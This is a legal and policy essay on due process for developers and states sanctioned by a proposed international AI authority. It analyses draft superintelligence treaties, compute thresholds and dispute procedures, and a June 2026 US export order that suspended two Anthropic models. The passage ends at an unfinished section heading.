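# Due process for firms and states sanctioned by an international AI authority

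## What does due process mean when an international body decides?

Due process is the protection that a public authority owes to a person, a firm or a state when it decides something against them. The authority has to tell them what it is doing and why, let them answer, and give them somewhere to complain. National constitutions and administrative law developed these duties, and national courts enforce them against governments. International bodies now also make decisions against particular parties. The UN Security Council orders asset freezes on named people, sports bodies ban athletes for doping, and the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, lists countries whose controls it finds inadequate. These bodies' procedures vary widely. *Accountability of international organisations for human rights violations* (2013), by the legal affairs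 committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, describes the mechanisms for holding international organisations to account as "relatively underdeveloped", and in some cases non-existent.

No international AI authority exists yet, if the term means a treaty body with power to bar or restrict AI models, training runs or computing facilities. Suppose one did, and it ordered a developer to halt a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model. The authority believes the run has passed the compute threshold, the amount of computation above which its treaty requires approval. It also believes, based partly on evidence from one member state's intelligence service, that an early version of the model showed a dangerous skill in tests. The developer replies that the authority miscounted the computation and that the testers ran the test badly. The authority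 has no police, so it sends its binding stop order to the state where the data centre stands (the implementing state), which has to make the firm comply.

### The elements of a fair procedure

The developer needs notice before it can do anything else, so the authority must tell it that an order exists or is coming and what the order is based on. An international body normally deals with governments, so it might inform only the implementing state, and the firm would then learn of the order when officials arrived at the data centre. Notice also requires a rule that the firm could have known in advance. *Legality, Legitimacy, and Accountability* (Gordon 2025) introduces a volume on sanctions in which Erich Ferrari begins his account of due process with this requirement: a person should know clearly what the law requires, then learn the accusations, see the evidence behind them and have a chance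 to respond to both. For the developer, clear law would mean a published method for counting computation, including whether abandoned experiments count.

A statement of reasons sets out the facts and rules behind the decision in enough detail for the firm to answer them. A developer cannot answer "The run poses an unacceptable risk", but it can contest a date, a figure or the power records behind the figure. *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart, 2005) found that few international bodies outside courts give reasons. It cites the world anti-doping rules, which require a written, reasoned decision against an athlete. It also cites the Security Council's sanctions lists, where the country proposing a name had to justify it, at least internally, though reasons that only the committee sees do not help the person listed.

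Access to evidence lets the firm test the reasons. The developer would want the test results, the prompts the testers used and the counting method. It would probably not get the intelligence report, which would then be closed evidence, meaning that the decision-maker or judge sees it but the accused party does not.

A hearing is the chance to reply to someone who can still change the outcome. It need not be oral. In a dispute over counting, an engineer's memorandum may be more useful than a day of oral argument. European lawyers use the term "rights of defence" for the rights to know the case, see the evidence and reply before an adverse decision becomes final.

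An independent decision-maker is someone other than the inspectors who built the case. For an AI authority, the decision-maker would also have to be independent of governments, because a member state voting on the order may be home to the developer's main competitor. Security Council committees are far from this ideal. According to Kingsbury and colleagues, they usually regard themselves as purely political bodies, in no way comparable to administrative agencies.

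An appeal takes the decision to a second body, as when athletes challenge doping bans at the Court of Arbitration for Sport. Its value depends on what remedy the winner can get. The World Bank's Inspection Panel hears complaints from people affected by Bank projects, but it can only report and recommend. A developer that won its appeal after six months would want the order lifted and probably compensation for the lost time. It could not count on suing for that money in a national court, because international organisations generally have immunity there.

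### Who stands accused, when they speak, and what the reviewer may change

The stop order applies to a firm, but the treaty binds the implementing state, so if that state lets the run continue, the authority's next step would be a noncompliance finding, a formal decision that the state has broken its obligations. The developer and its government then face different accusations, and their interests may not match. The government may agree with the order, or may not want to use its diplomatic influence to defend a company. This matters a great deal where only states have standing, the right to bring a case. Under the Security Council's early delisting procedure, people on a sanctions list had no procedural rights of their own and had to persuade the government of their country of residence or citizenship to act for them.

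Existing bodies also differ on when they hear from those they sanction. The Financial Action Task Force invited governments, including non-members, to comment before it listed them. The Security Council ordered people's assets frozen and gave them only a limited chance to challenge the decision afterwards. A hearing beforehand can prevent a mistake that a later hearing may be unable to repair. A paused training run can often resume from a saved copy, but a deleted model may be gone for good. For this reason, many legal systems treat an interim measure, a temporary order made before anyone has fully decided the facts, more leniently than a final one.

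The last distinction concerns the reviewer's powers. In a full review, a tribunal could recount the developer's computation, find it below the threshold and lift the order. In a legality review, it would ask whether the authority had the power to issue the order, followed its own procedure and gave adequate reasons. An order based on an honest miscount might stand under legality review, so an appeal limited to legality could do little for a developer whose only defence is that the numbers are wrong.

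### Why no general rule binds international organisations

Human rights law contains the most obvious candidates for a binding rule. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, guarantees a fair hearing before an independent tribunal, and Articles 6 and 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights contain similar guarantees. But the parties to the Covenant are states, and an international AI authority could not join them unless they amended the treaty. States also wrote Article 14 for their own courts, and the Covenant's complaints procedure is open to individuals, not companies.

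Daugirdas (2016), in *How and Why International Law Binds International Organizations*, argues that in the vast majority of cases, a treaty such as the Covenant would not bind an organisation like the authority just because its member states had signed it. An organisation is a legal person separate from its members, and treaties bind it, as they bind a state, only with its consent. A 1986 convention on the treaties of international organisations contains the same rule, though it had only 31 of the 35 ratifications it needed to enter into force when she wrote. Several scholars reject her view, but organisations have agreed with it in comments to the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law.

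That leaves general international law, meaning custom and the principles that legal systems share. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, said in a 1980 opinion about the World Health Organization and Egypt that general rules of international law bind international organisations. Daugirdas points out that the Court offered no support for this statement and left its exact meaning unclear. She concludes that general international law binds organisations by default. The states that create an organisation can agree on different rules for dealings among themselves, except for rules that no state may set aside, such as the prohibition of genocide. So even if a duty to hear the accused belongs to general international law, the founders of an AI authority might be able to exclude it in the treaty.

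### Where a duty could come from

The authority's own treaty is the most direct source of due process, because the founders can write protections into it. International organisations already know how to run tribunals, since most have one for their staff. In 2003, for example, the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization upheld parts of a complaint by José Bustani, whom the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had dismissed as its director-general after confrontations with the United States. Officials of an AI authority would very likely have such a tribunal from the first day, but a developer that the authority shut down would have one only if the drafters thought of it and the member states agreed.

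A second source is the general principles of law, which lawyers derive from rules that appear consistently in national legal systems and fit the international setting. The right to reply before a penalty is a strong candidate. Turning a principle into a procedure is harder, as the debate over UN sanctions showed. Fassbender (2006), in *Targeted Sanctions and Due Process*, examined the Security Council's responsibility to ensure fair and clear procedures for the people and entities it sanctions. He quotes a Danish paper for a Council debate that year, which found broad support for respecting human rights in the fight against terrorism but described the practical application as "still under development". Hovell (2016), in *Due process in the United Nations*, doubts that searching the traditional sources of law is the right method. She would look instead to what due process is for, namely accurate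 decisions, respect for the people affected, and the public interest. She also argues that the UN has weakened its own authority by denying due process, both in its sanctions and in its response to the cholera outbreak in Haiti that followed the arrival of UN peacekeepers in 2010.

The human rights duties of the implementing state may prove the most useful to a developer, because the officials who cut the power to its data centre work for a government that keeps its own obligations. The European Court of Human Rights accepts that states acting through an international organisation cannot always secure the full protection of the European Convention, but it requires them to ensure a roughly equivalent standard. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999) it let Germany grant the European Space Agency immunity from an employment claim, partly because the workers had other reasonable ways to pursue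 it. Challenges to implementation can also put pressure on the international body. Three Swedish citizens of Somali descent challenged the European rules that applied UN sanctions to them, and the European Court of First Instance refused them provisional relief in 2002. Soon afterwards the Security Council's committee removed two of them from the list and created a general procedure for delisting requests. The later *Kadi* rulings of the European courts put much stronger pressure on the UN system.

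This route would make enforcement uneven. A developer in a country with strong courts could get its stop order suspended, while a competitor elsewhere under an identical order could not. States that enforced the authority's rules faithfully would have reason to complain.

### Global administrative law and its critics

The best-known attempt to draw these fragments together is the 2005 article by Kingsbury and colleagues. They argued that much of what international bodies do is ordinary administration, because they make rules and decide cases below the level of treaties. They called the emerging law around this activity global administrative law, and defined it as the mechanisms, principles and practices that make such bodies accountable, in particular through transparency, participation, reasoned decisions, legality and effective review. Their account is partly descriptive, and its evidence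 includes the doping rules, the Task Force's consultations and the World Bank's panel. One strand of the argument, which starts from individual rights, applies directly to the developer, because on that view it makes no difference whether a national or an international regulator interferes with those rights.

The main objection is that the account applies domestic standards to international bodies that lack the institutions that make those standards work at home. When a national court reviews a regulator, it asks whether the regulator stayed within a statute that an elected legislature passed. The world has no such legislature, and no standing court with general power to review international bodies. Kingsbury and colleagues concede both points, and describe the International Court of Justice's review of international organisations as episodic. The problem would be especially serious for an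 AI authority, because rival governments would negotiate its "statute" and might leave words like "dangerous" vague on purpose.

Harlow (2006), in *Global Administrative Law*, considers administrative law primarily a Western construct that protects Western interests, and warns that it may harm developing economies. She also objects to courts taking over political questions, and would rather keep a diversity of systems than look for universal principles. Xavier, in *Top Heavy*, disputes the claim that these principles make global institutions legitimate and so benefit the people of the Global South. The encyclopedia entry *Global Administrative Law* (2016) reports the related criticism that focusing on fair process leaves existing inequalities of power in place.

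These objections apply more strongly to some elements of due process than to others. An authority can send a notice, explain its decision and read a reply without a world parliament. The missing institutions matter most for independent review, because somebody has to create the reviewer and pay for it. The standards' Western origin is a stronger reason to question who gets to use them than to doubt that a firm in Nairobi would want to know why its data centre was shut down. Firms with large legal departments will make better use of hearings, and an authority that offered hearings to all could still hear mostly from the richest.

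Fifteen years on, Kingsbury (2020), in *Frontiers of Global Administrative Law in the 2020s*, described an uneven record. International bodies had adopted these procedures for mixed reasons, including to get courts, regulators and firms to accept their decisions. He also acknowledged that the procedures cause delay, leave less room to negotiate, and in security matters risk defeating the purpose of the regime through transparency. In his view, they are most needed where a regime has to prevent free riding or may impose serious deprivations on people. A body that halts AI training would impose heavy losses and have secrets to keep, so both the need for these procedures and the risk from transparency would apply to it.

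### What protects a state

A state starts from a stronger position than a firm, because the system rests on state consent. A government that never joined the treaty would owe the authority nothing under it. Daugirdas adds that states cannot set up an organisation to escape the general obligations they owe to outsiders. Sovereign equality, the principle that no state ranks above another in law, also gives each member a claim to the same procedure. Kingsbury and colleagues think that rights for states may suit a world of deep disagreement better than rights for individuals, and they cite arms control as a field that has traditionally worked this way.

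States also have a right to be heard. When the United States restricted shrimp imports to protect sea turtles, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body found that exporting countries had no formal opportunity "to be heard, or to respond to any arguments" against them. It required the United States to provide one.

The requirement of consent protects a non-member from the authority's orders, but much less from pressure by the authority's members. Pierre-Emmanuel Dupont, another contributor to the volume that Gordon introduces, explains that a state may generally choose its trading partners unless a treaty or other rule obliges it to trade. Members could therefore stop selling chips to a country outside the treaty, and may owe it no hearing first. However, economic pressure arguably becomes unlawful when its real aim is to coerce a state on matters it may decide freely, such as its political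 or economic system. The main dispute would be whether AI training is such a matter, or whether its dangers to neighbouring states mean that it is not.

### How much process is due

Granting every element of due process in full for every order would be slow, but granting none would be arbitrary. American law has a test for deciding how much process is due. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered whether officials had to hold an evidentiary hearing before they stopped a man's disability benefits. It held that they did not, and upheld the administrative procedures that the statute already contained. Due process, the Court said, calls for "such procedural protections as the particular situation demands", and it named three factors to weigh: the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of extra safeguards;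 and the government's interest, including the burden of more procedure.

For the halted training run, the private interest is large but depends on how long the order lasts. Two weeks of idle chips is an expense, but after six months the developer may lose its product. The risk of error differs between the authority's two grounds. A short written exchange would catch most mistakes in a count of computation, which rests on records, whereas a judgment that the model is dangerous rests on contested tests, so a full hearing with access to the results would add much more. The authority's interest depends on when the harm could occur. If the danger lies in the training itself, or in theft of the model, every day of hearings carries risk. If it lies only in release, the authority could let the run finish and bar release until it had heard the developer, so halting the run before a hearing would be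 much harder to defend.

On these facts, the test probably supports a brief halt with immediate notice and reasons, a chance to reply in writing about the computation within days, and a hearing on the danger soon after. It would not support an order to delete the model before any hearing.

Part of the 1976 reasoning transfers badly to AI developers. A benefits claimant who won the later hearing received full retroactive relief, as the encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)* notes. A developer that wins a late hearing cannot recover its lost lead over competitors, and an authority with immunity and no compensation fund would not even pay for the idle chips. The test is also a rule of American constitutional law that an international body would have to choose to adopt, and Harlow's complaint about Western constructs applies to it directly. Finally, an authority that balances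 its own urgency against a developer's losses judges the third factor in its own case, which is a good reason to write the minimum (notice, reasons and a date for the hearing) into the treaty instead of letting the authority settle it order by order.

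## What would an international AI authority decide, and what appeals do the proposals allow?

So far governments have only asked for talks about such a treaty. On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Frontier models are the most capable of their time. By the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, according to the Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and the president of the European Commission. The Jakarta Post reported in *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

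The signatories ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution". They want it to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). A capability threshold is a level of dangerous skill in a model. The statement is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, as Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

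None of the three functions includes the power to halt a training run. Someone would still have to decide whether a particular model had crossed a threshold, and a developer might dispute that finding as strongly as an order, because governments would act on it. Stubb would personally prefer a new UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), but he left the form open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN. The organisers also chose not to ask for a pause in development.

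António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the call, and within days the heads of major AI firms asked the UN to set controls on their technology (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). On 9 November, governments, researchers and AI companies pledged in the Paris declaration to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). Such a pledge produces no decision that anyone could appeal. The US government barred two AI models in June 2026, but it acted on its own authority.

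### A treaty text to test

Researchers have gone further than governments by drafting whole treaties. The most useful one here is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles with commentary. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to prevent the building of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe. They concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and they treat the numbers in it as guesses.

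An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters say they are "not well-versed in international law", so a missing appeal provision may be an oversight rather than a deliberate choice. The two versions share most of their wording but differ greatly on who decides.

| Matter | If Anyone Builds It (online draft) | Scher and colleagues (paper of November 2025) |
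|---|---|---|
| Organisation | International Superintelligence Agency | A coalition of states with a Coalition Technical Body |
| Executive Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Finding that a state broke the rules | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Request to train between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Thirty days' silence counts as approval, but the agency may extend the period without limit | Needs written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors |
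| Complaint about a slow answer | The state may appeal to the Director-General or the Council | No provision |
| Information on a declared run | Confidential, unless the agency finds a violation; then all members get enough to judge for themselves | Goes to the United States and China |

The paper's version concentrates power in the US and Chinese governments. Scher and colleagues defend this as a reflection of "underlying geopolitical realities", because no agreement would work without both countries. The online draft also assured a state accused over a declared run that every other member would see enough of the evidence to form its own view, but in the paper only Washington and Beijing have that assurance.

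### The decisions

The provisions below come from the paper except where the online draft is named. Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires no permission for runs below 10^22. For runs in between, the developer's government must notify the Technical Body beforehand and provide the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the computation. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must then each approve the run in writing, and either may refuse or demand changes.

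A run of 10^22 FLOP would take about a week on sixteen Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. The upper limit is low compared with the roughly 3×10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025. Further training of existing models has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP.

The article also lets the Technical Body pause an approved run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring of that run turns up "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the body considers it safe to continue. The article sets no date for reviewing the pause and doesn't require the body to give the developer reasons.

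Any computing cluster with more capacity than sixteen H100s must be in a facility that the state has declared. States have 120 days to find and register all such clusters, and must update the register every 90 days. The Technical Body must approve each transfer of chips in advance. Under the online draft, operators must switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, which could be the most expensive decision of all for a data-centre owner. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could centralise chips through its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes, which requires it to compensate owners. Owners in other countries would get whatever compensation their own law provides.

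Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence or undermine verification, including work on better training methods for general-purpose systems and more efficient AI chips. A division of the Technical Body sorts this research into controlled research, which it monitors, and prohibited research. States must stop their researchers from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research, and national agencies impose the penalties. Applied work in fields such as medicine and climate modelling stays legal if it does not advance general capabilities, but a researcher acting in good faith may not know whether a project would.

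The Director-General, who heads the Technical Body, may immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of the monitored clusters or the boundary of restricted research where waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. This power is sensible, because an algorithm that makes a small training run dangerous could appear without warning. But the clause doesn't require the change to be published in advance or exempt work already under way, so a developer could start a lawful run and find itself in breach halfway through. The online draft gives the Council 24 hours to seek consensus on such a change, after which a majority of those voting decides.

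### Article XI: how one state accuses another

The procedure for disputes has four steps:

1. Any member state may raise a concern about another member. It notifies that state, and also the Director-General and the Council.
2. The accused state acknowledges the notification within 36 hours and provides clarification within five days.
3. If this does not settle the matter, the complaining state may ask the Council to help adjudicate. It may also request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site on short notice. If the Council approves one by consensus, the host must open the site within 24 hours. The Council can have the Technical Body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
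4. If the Council determines that there was a violation, it can require more monitoring or restrictions, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend protective actions.

The drafters adapted the five-day limit for a state's response from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to ten days. They wanted rulings to come fast enough that other states would wait for one before acting on their own. But the deadlines bind only the accused, not the Council, so a state could answer in five days and then wait for months under suspicion.

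Five days may be enough for a state to answer a claim about a hidden data centre, by opening the building, or a claim about how much computation was used. It is a short time to dispute test results, and the article does not require the accuser to supply the test, or any other evidence, with its notification. The accused state also has no right to comment on the inspectors' findings, attend the closed sessions or receive a reasoned decision. Scher and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages states to take disputes to the International Court of Justice where appropriate, but their own Article XI has no similar clause.

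### Article XII: protective actions

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues allows member states to use force. Under Article XII, a member may act on "credible evidence" that a state or any other actor is carrying out activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or imminently intends to. The target need not be a member. The permitted measures include cyber operations to sabotage AI development, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware.

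The article requires an action to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, states should first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. They must minimise harm to civilians where practicable, and they may not use the action to annex territory or change a regime. At the start or "as soon as security permits", the acting state must publicly state the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and promise to stop when the target meets those conditions. It need not disclose its evidence. The action ends when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, when the chips have been surrendered or destroyed, or when the acting state concludes that the threat has passed.

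Members can act without permission or a finding of violation under Article XI, and the Council reviews each action only afterwards. If the Council finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can use the measures in Article XI against the state that acted. The article provides no compensation for a data centre owner who turns out to have been innocent.

A definition in Article II makes this more serious. It directs members to assume that unauthorised AI development aims to create superintelligence if it breaks the training limits. A run slightly over 10^24 FLOP would therefore meet the test of aim in Article XII, whatever the developer was trying to build. The assumption has no exception for an honest miscount. The requirements of necessity and proportionality would still protect the developer in principle, but the state considering the strike would apply them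 itself.

The draft bases Article XII on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but this basis is contestable. Article 51 concerns self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers an attack that is only about to happen. The draft goes further, because it requires only that the prohibited development be imminent, and that development may come years before any harm. Members could agree among themselves not to treat such actions as aggression, as the draft provides, but their promise could not bind a country outside the agreement.

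Scher and colleagues defend the article by arguing that states will take protective actions with or without a treaty, and they cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. Written conditions, a public statement and a later review are better than no safeguards. This is a reasonable argument, but it supports the conditions more than the authorisation. A treaty could include the conditions and leave the legality of force to the Charter.

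### Who may complain, and to whom

The developer whose training run the authority has paused has no standing under Article XI, because only a member state may raise a concern. It must persuade its government to act. Even if the government agreed, the procedure would suit the complaint poorly, because Article XI provides for one state to notify another and the complaint is about the Technical Body.

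A developer in the United States or China has a better option, because each Council member may veto decisions of the Technical Body. An American firm could ask the US government to veto the pause, while a developer in Toronto would have to convince a foreign government. The veto is a poor substitute for an appeal, though, because the government using it need not give reasons or examine the evidence, and could lift a well-founded order as easily as a mistaken one.

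The online draft contains the only true appeal in either version. A state may complain to the Director-General or the Council about excessive delay in reviewing a proposed run, but not about a refusal. The paper dropped this appeal and the rule that silence counts as approval, so an inspector could block a run indefinitely by neither approving nor refusing it.

Researchers are slightly better protected, because the division that classifies research must answer questions from researchers and organisations about where the boundaries lie, and it may change the boundaries at their request. This amounts to a right to ask for advice, and a researcher whom a national agency penalises would have to rely on national courts, which might decide that they cannot review the classification itself.

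The draft gives informants much more protection. People who report violations in good faith get confidential channels, protection from retaliation and an offer of asylum for themselves and their families, and a state that mistreats them violates the agreement. These protections are justified because secret training may be visible only to the people working on it. But the accused may then be unable to identify their accuser, and the draft gives accused people and firms no matching protections.

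No outside body reviews the Council's decisions. In the online draft, a Conference of all member states considers compliance matters that the Council reports to it and receives the Council's reviews of protective actions, so these at least reach a wider audience. The paper provides only for a conference every three years to assess how the agreement works, which is of little use in a dispute over one training run.

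Scher and colleagues justify the high bar for major revisions partly by the risk that "overzealous actors" might impose misguided restrictions, and they suggest narrow authority, multilateral control and transparency as guards against abuse. These safeguards let governments check one another, so a developer benefits from them only when its interests match those of a government with a vote.

### When the accused sits on the Council

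Suppose that China accuses the United States of running a secret training programme. Under the paper's rules, the Council decides by consensus, and the United States is one of its two members. The rules don't require it to recuse itself, so the Council could find a violation only if the United States agreed that it had committed one. The United States could also refuse a challenge inspection of its own site. In practice, the Article XI process would stop after the five-day clarification.

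China could still act alone on credible evidence under Article XII. If a dispute deadlocked, both countries would therefore have to choose between doing nothing and taking a protective action, which could include attacking the other's data centres without breaching the agreement. The review afterwards would also need consensus, so it could not condemn the action unless the state that carried it out agreed. Neither of the two most powerful members could lose a case against the other without agreeing to the ruling.

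The United States and China can find a country outside the Council in violation and require it to give up its AI hardware, and that country has no vote. The Council may invite other members to its deliberations and share sensitive information with them, but the accused country has no right to attend. Withdrawing would not help it much, because a state must give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters in that time. It also remains open to protective actions after it leaves.

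The usual remedy for this problem is to exclude the accused from the vote. The UN Charter does so in part, by requiring a state that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on its peaceful settlement. With only two members the remedy fails, because if the United States abstains, China becomes both accuser and sole judge. The online draft is better in this respect, because its council has fifteen members with one vote each and no veto, so an accused great power could lose by eight votes to seven. It also lets the accused vote, but excluding one member of fifteen would be easy. The harder problem is that the United States and China are much less likely to join a council that can outvote them, even though it would be fairer to everyone else. This is presumably why the later version abandoned the design. Both might more readily accept a panel of outside experts that establishes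 the facts and leaves the consequences to the Council.

### Other designs

In *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) propose banning the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. They leave the agency that would enforce the cap and its procedures (including any for appeals) to later negotiations.

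*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify whole jurisdictions instead of firms. The organisation would check whether a state's own regulation meets international standards, and participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. A developer would deal mainly with its national regulator and could use its national courts. This avoids much of the problem of standing, at least in countries with good courts. But if a country lost its certificate, even a careful firm there would lose its export markets because of its government's failings, and the dispute over the certificate would be between the state and the organisation.

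Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA sanctions firms and individuals directly. After a hearing panel decides a case, the loser can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which may reduce or increase the penalty, then to the SEC, which may cancel or reduce it, and finally to a federal court of appeals. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the appeals court in Washington provisionally stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion.

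FINRA's disciplinary process for brokerages gives the accused far more protection than either version of the draft treaty gives a developer. It also prevents the accused from acting as judge, because the last two stages are outside the organisation. The process takes time, but delay is easier to accept for brokerages, whose misconduct rarely threatens anyone beyond their customers and the markets. The model is easiest to copy within one country. An international body could immediately borrow FINRA's hearing panel and internal appeal, but not its outside reviewers, which are an American agency and American courts.

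## What happened when the US government barred two AI models in June 2026?

The nearest thing to a stop order so far came from a single government and applied to models already on sale rather than to a training run. On 9 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards against hacking-related work. Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, went to a limited group of users.

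At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence, until further notice, before exporting or transferring either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not say why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report.

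The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time (The Next Web, 2026), so it switched off both models for every customer.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. He kept Fable 5 barred and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

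### The "is informed" letter

US export controls normally work through published rules on which items need a licence and for which destinations. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an "is informed" letter instead lets the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office in charge of export controls, notify one company confidentially and in writing that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually for dealings with particular customers and often before issuing a public rule. An order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

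The bureau doesn't have to publish the letter, hold a hearing or invite comments. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires federal agencies to consult the public before they adopt a rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review licence applications, so an application by Anthropic to resume service could have faced more scrutiny within the government than the order that stopped the service.

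Lutnick cited two provisions, both described in HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence" use. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

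### Did the provisions fit?

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order also cut off civilians in other countries, such as Canada. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce could reply that it cannot tell which of a service's millions of remote users work for Chinese intelligence.

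The other provision raised a procedural question. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process that, by their reading, the Act requires before the government can treat a technology as emerging. They also asked when officials had first raised concerns with Anthropic, whether the company had a chance to fix the problem, and what would get the order lifted.

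The largest dispute is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that a chatbot does not release controlled technology to its users, because they see only its answers and never the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. It notes that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and that the bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release.

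Commerce can answer by pointing to distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. A foreign laboratory that asks enough questions can copy some of a model's abilities without ever seeing its weights, and Anthropic has itself warned about this. The essay replies that people can also reverse-engineer compiled software, yet the regulations don't treat showing it to a foreigner as an export. This reply is persuasive about the text of the regulations but less so about the danger of copying. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains the underlying problem, which is that the weights stay on American servers while access to a capability crosses the border.

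### Two accounts of the same week

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood that they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. After reviewing a demonstration, it concluded that the method exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards before release. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but said this order did not meet that standard.

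According to Axios, the administration's position is that Amazon raised concerns about a jailbreak and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* cites other press reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the White House cyber director, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in calls that the National Security Agency had verified the weakness. One report, based on a single source, added that officials suspected a China-linked group of having gained access. Kessler told the committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call.

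The accounts conflict less than they seem to, since officials may well have warned Anthropic by telephone and still sent it a letter that gave no reasons. The main disagreement is over how serious the weakness was, and outsiders can't settle it because Commerce has not published its evaluation. Anthropic is confident in its view but has a stake in the outcome. An open letter from more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, gives the company's view some outside support, but the signatories may not have seen the government's evidence.

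### How the order scores

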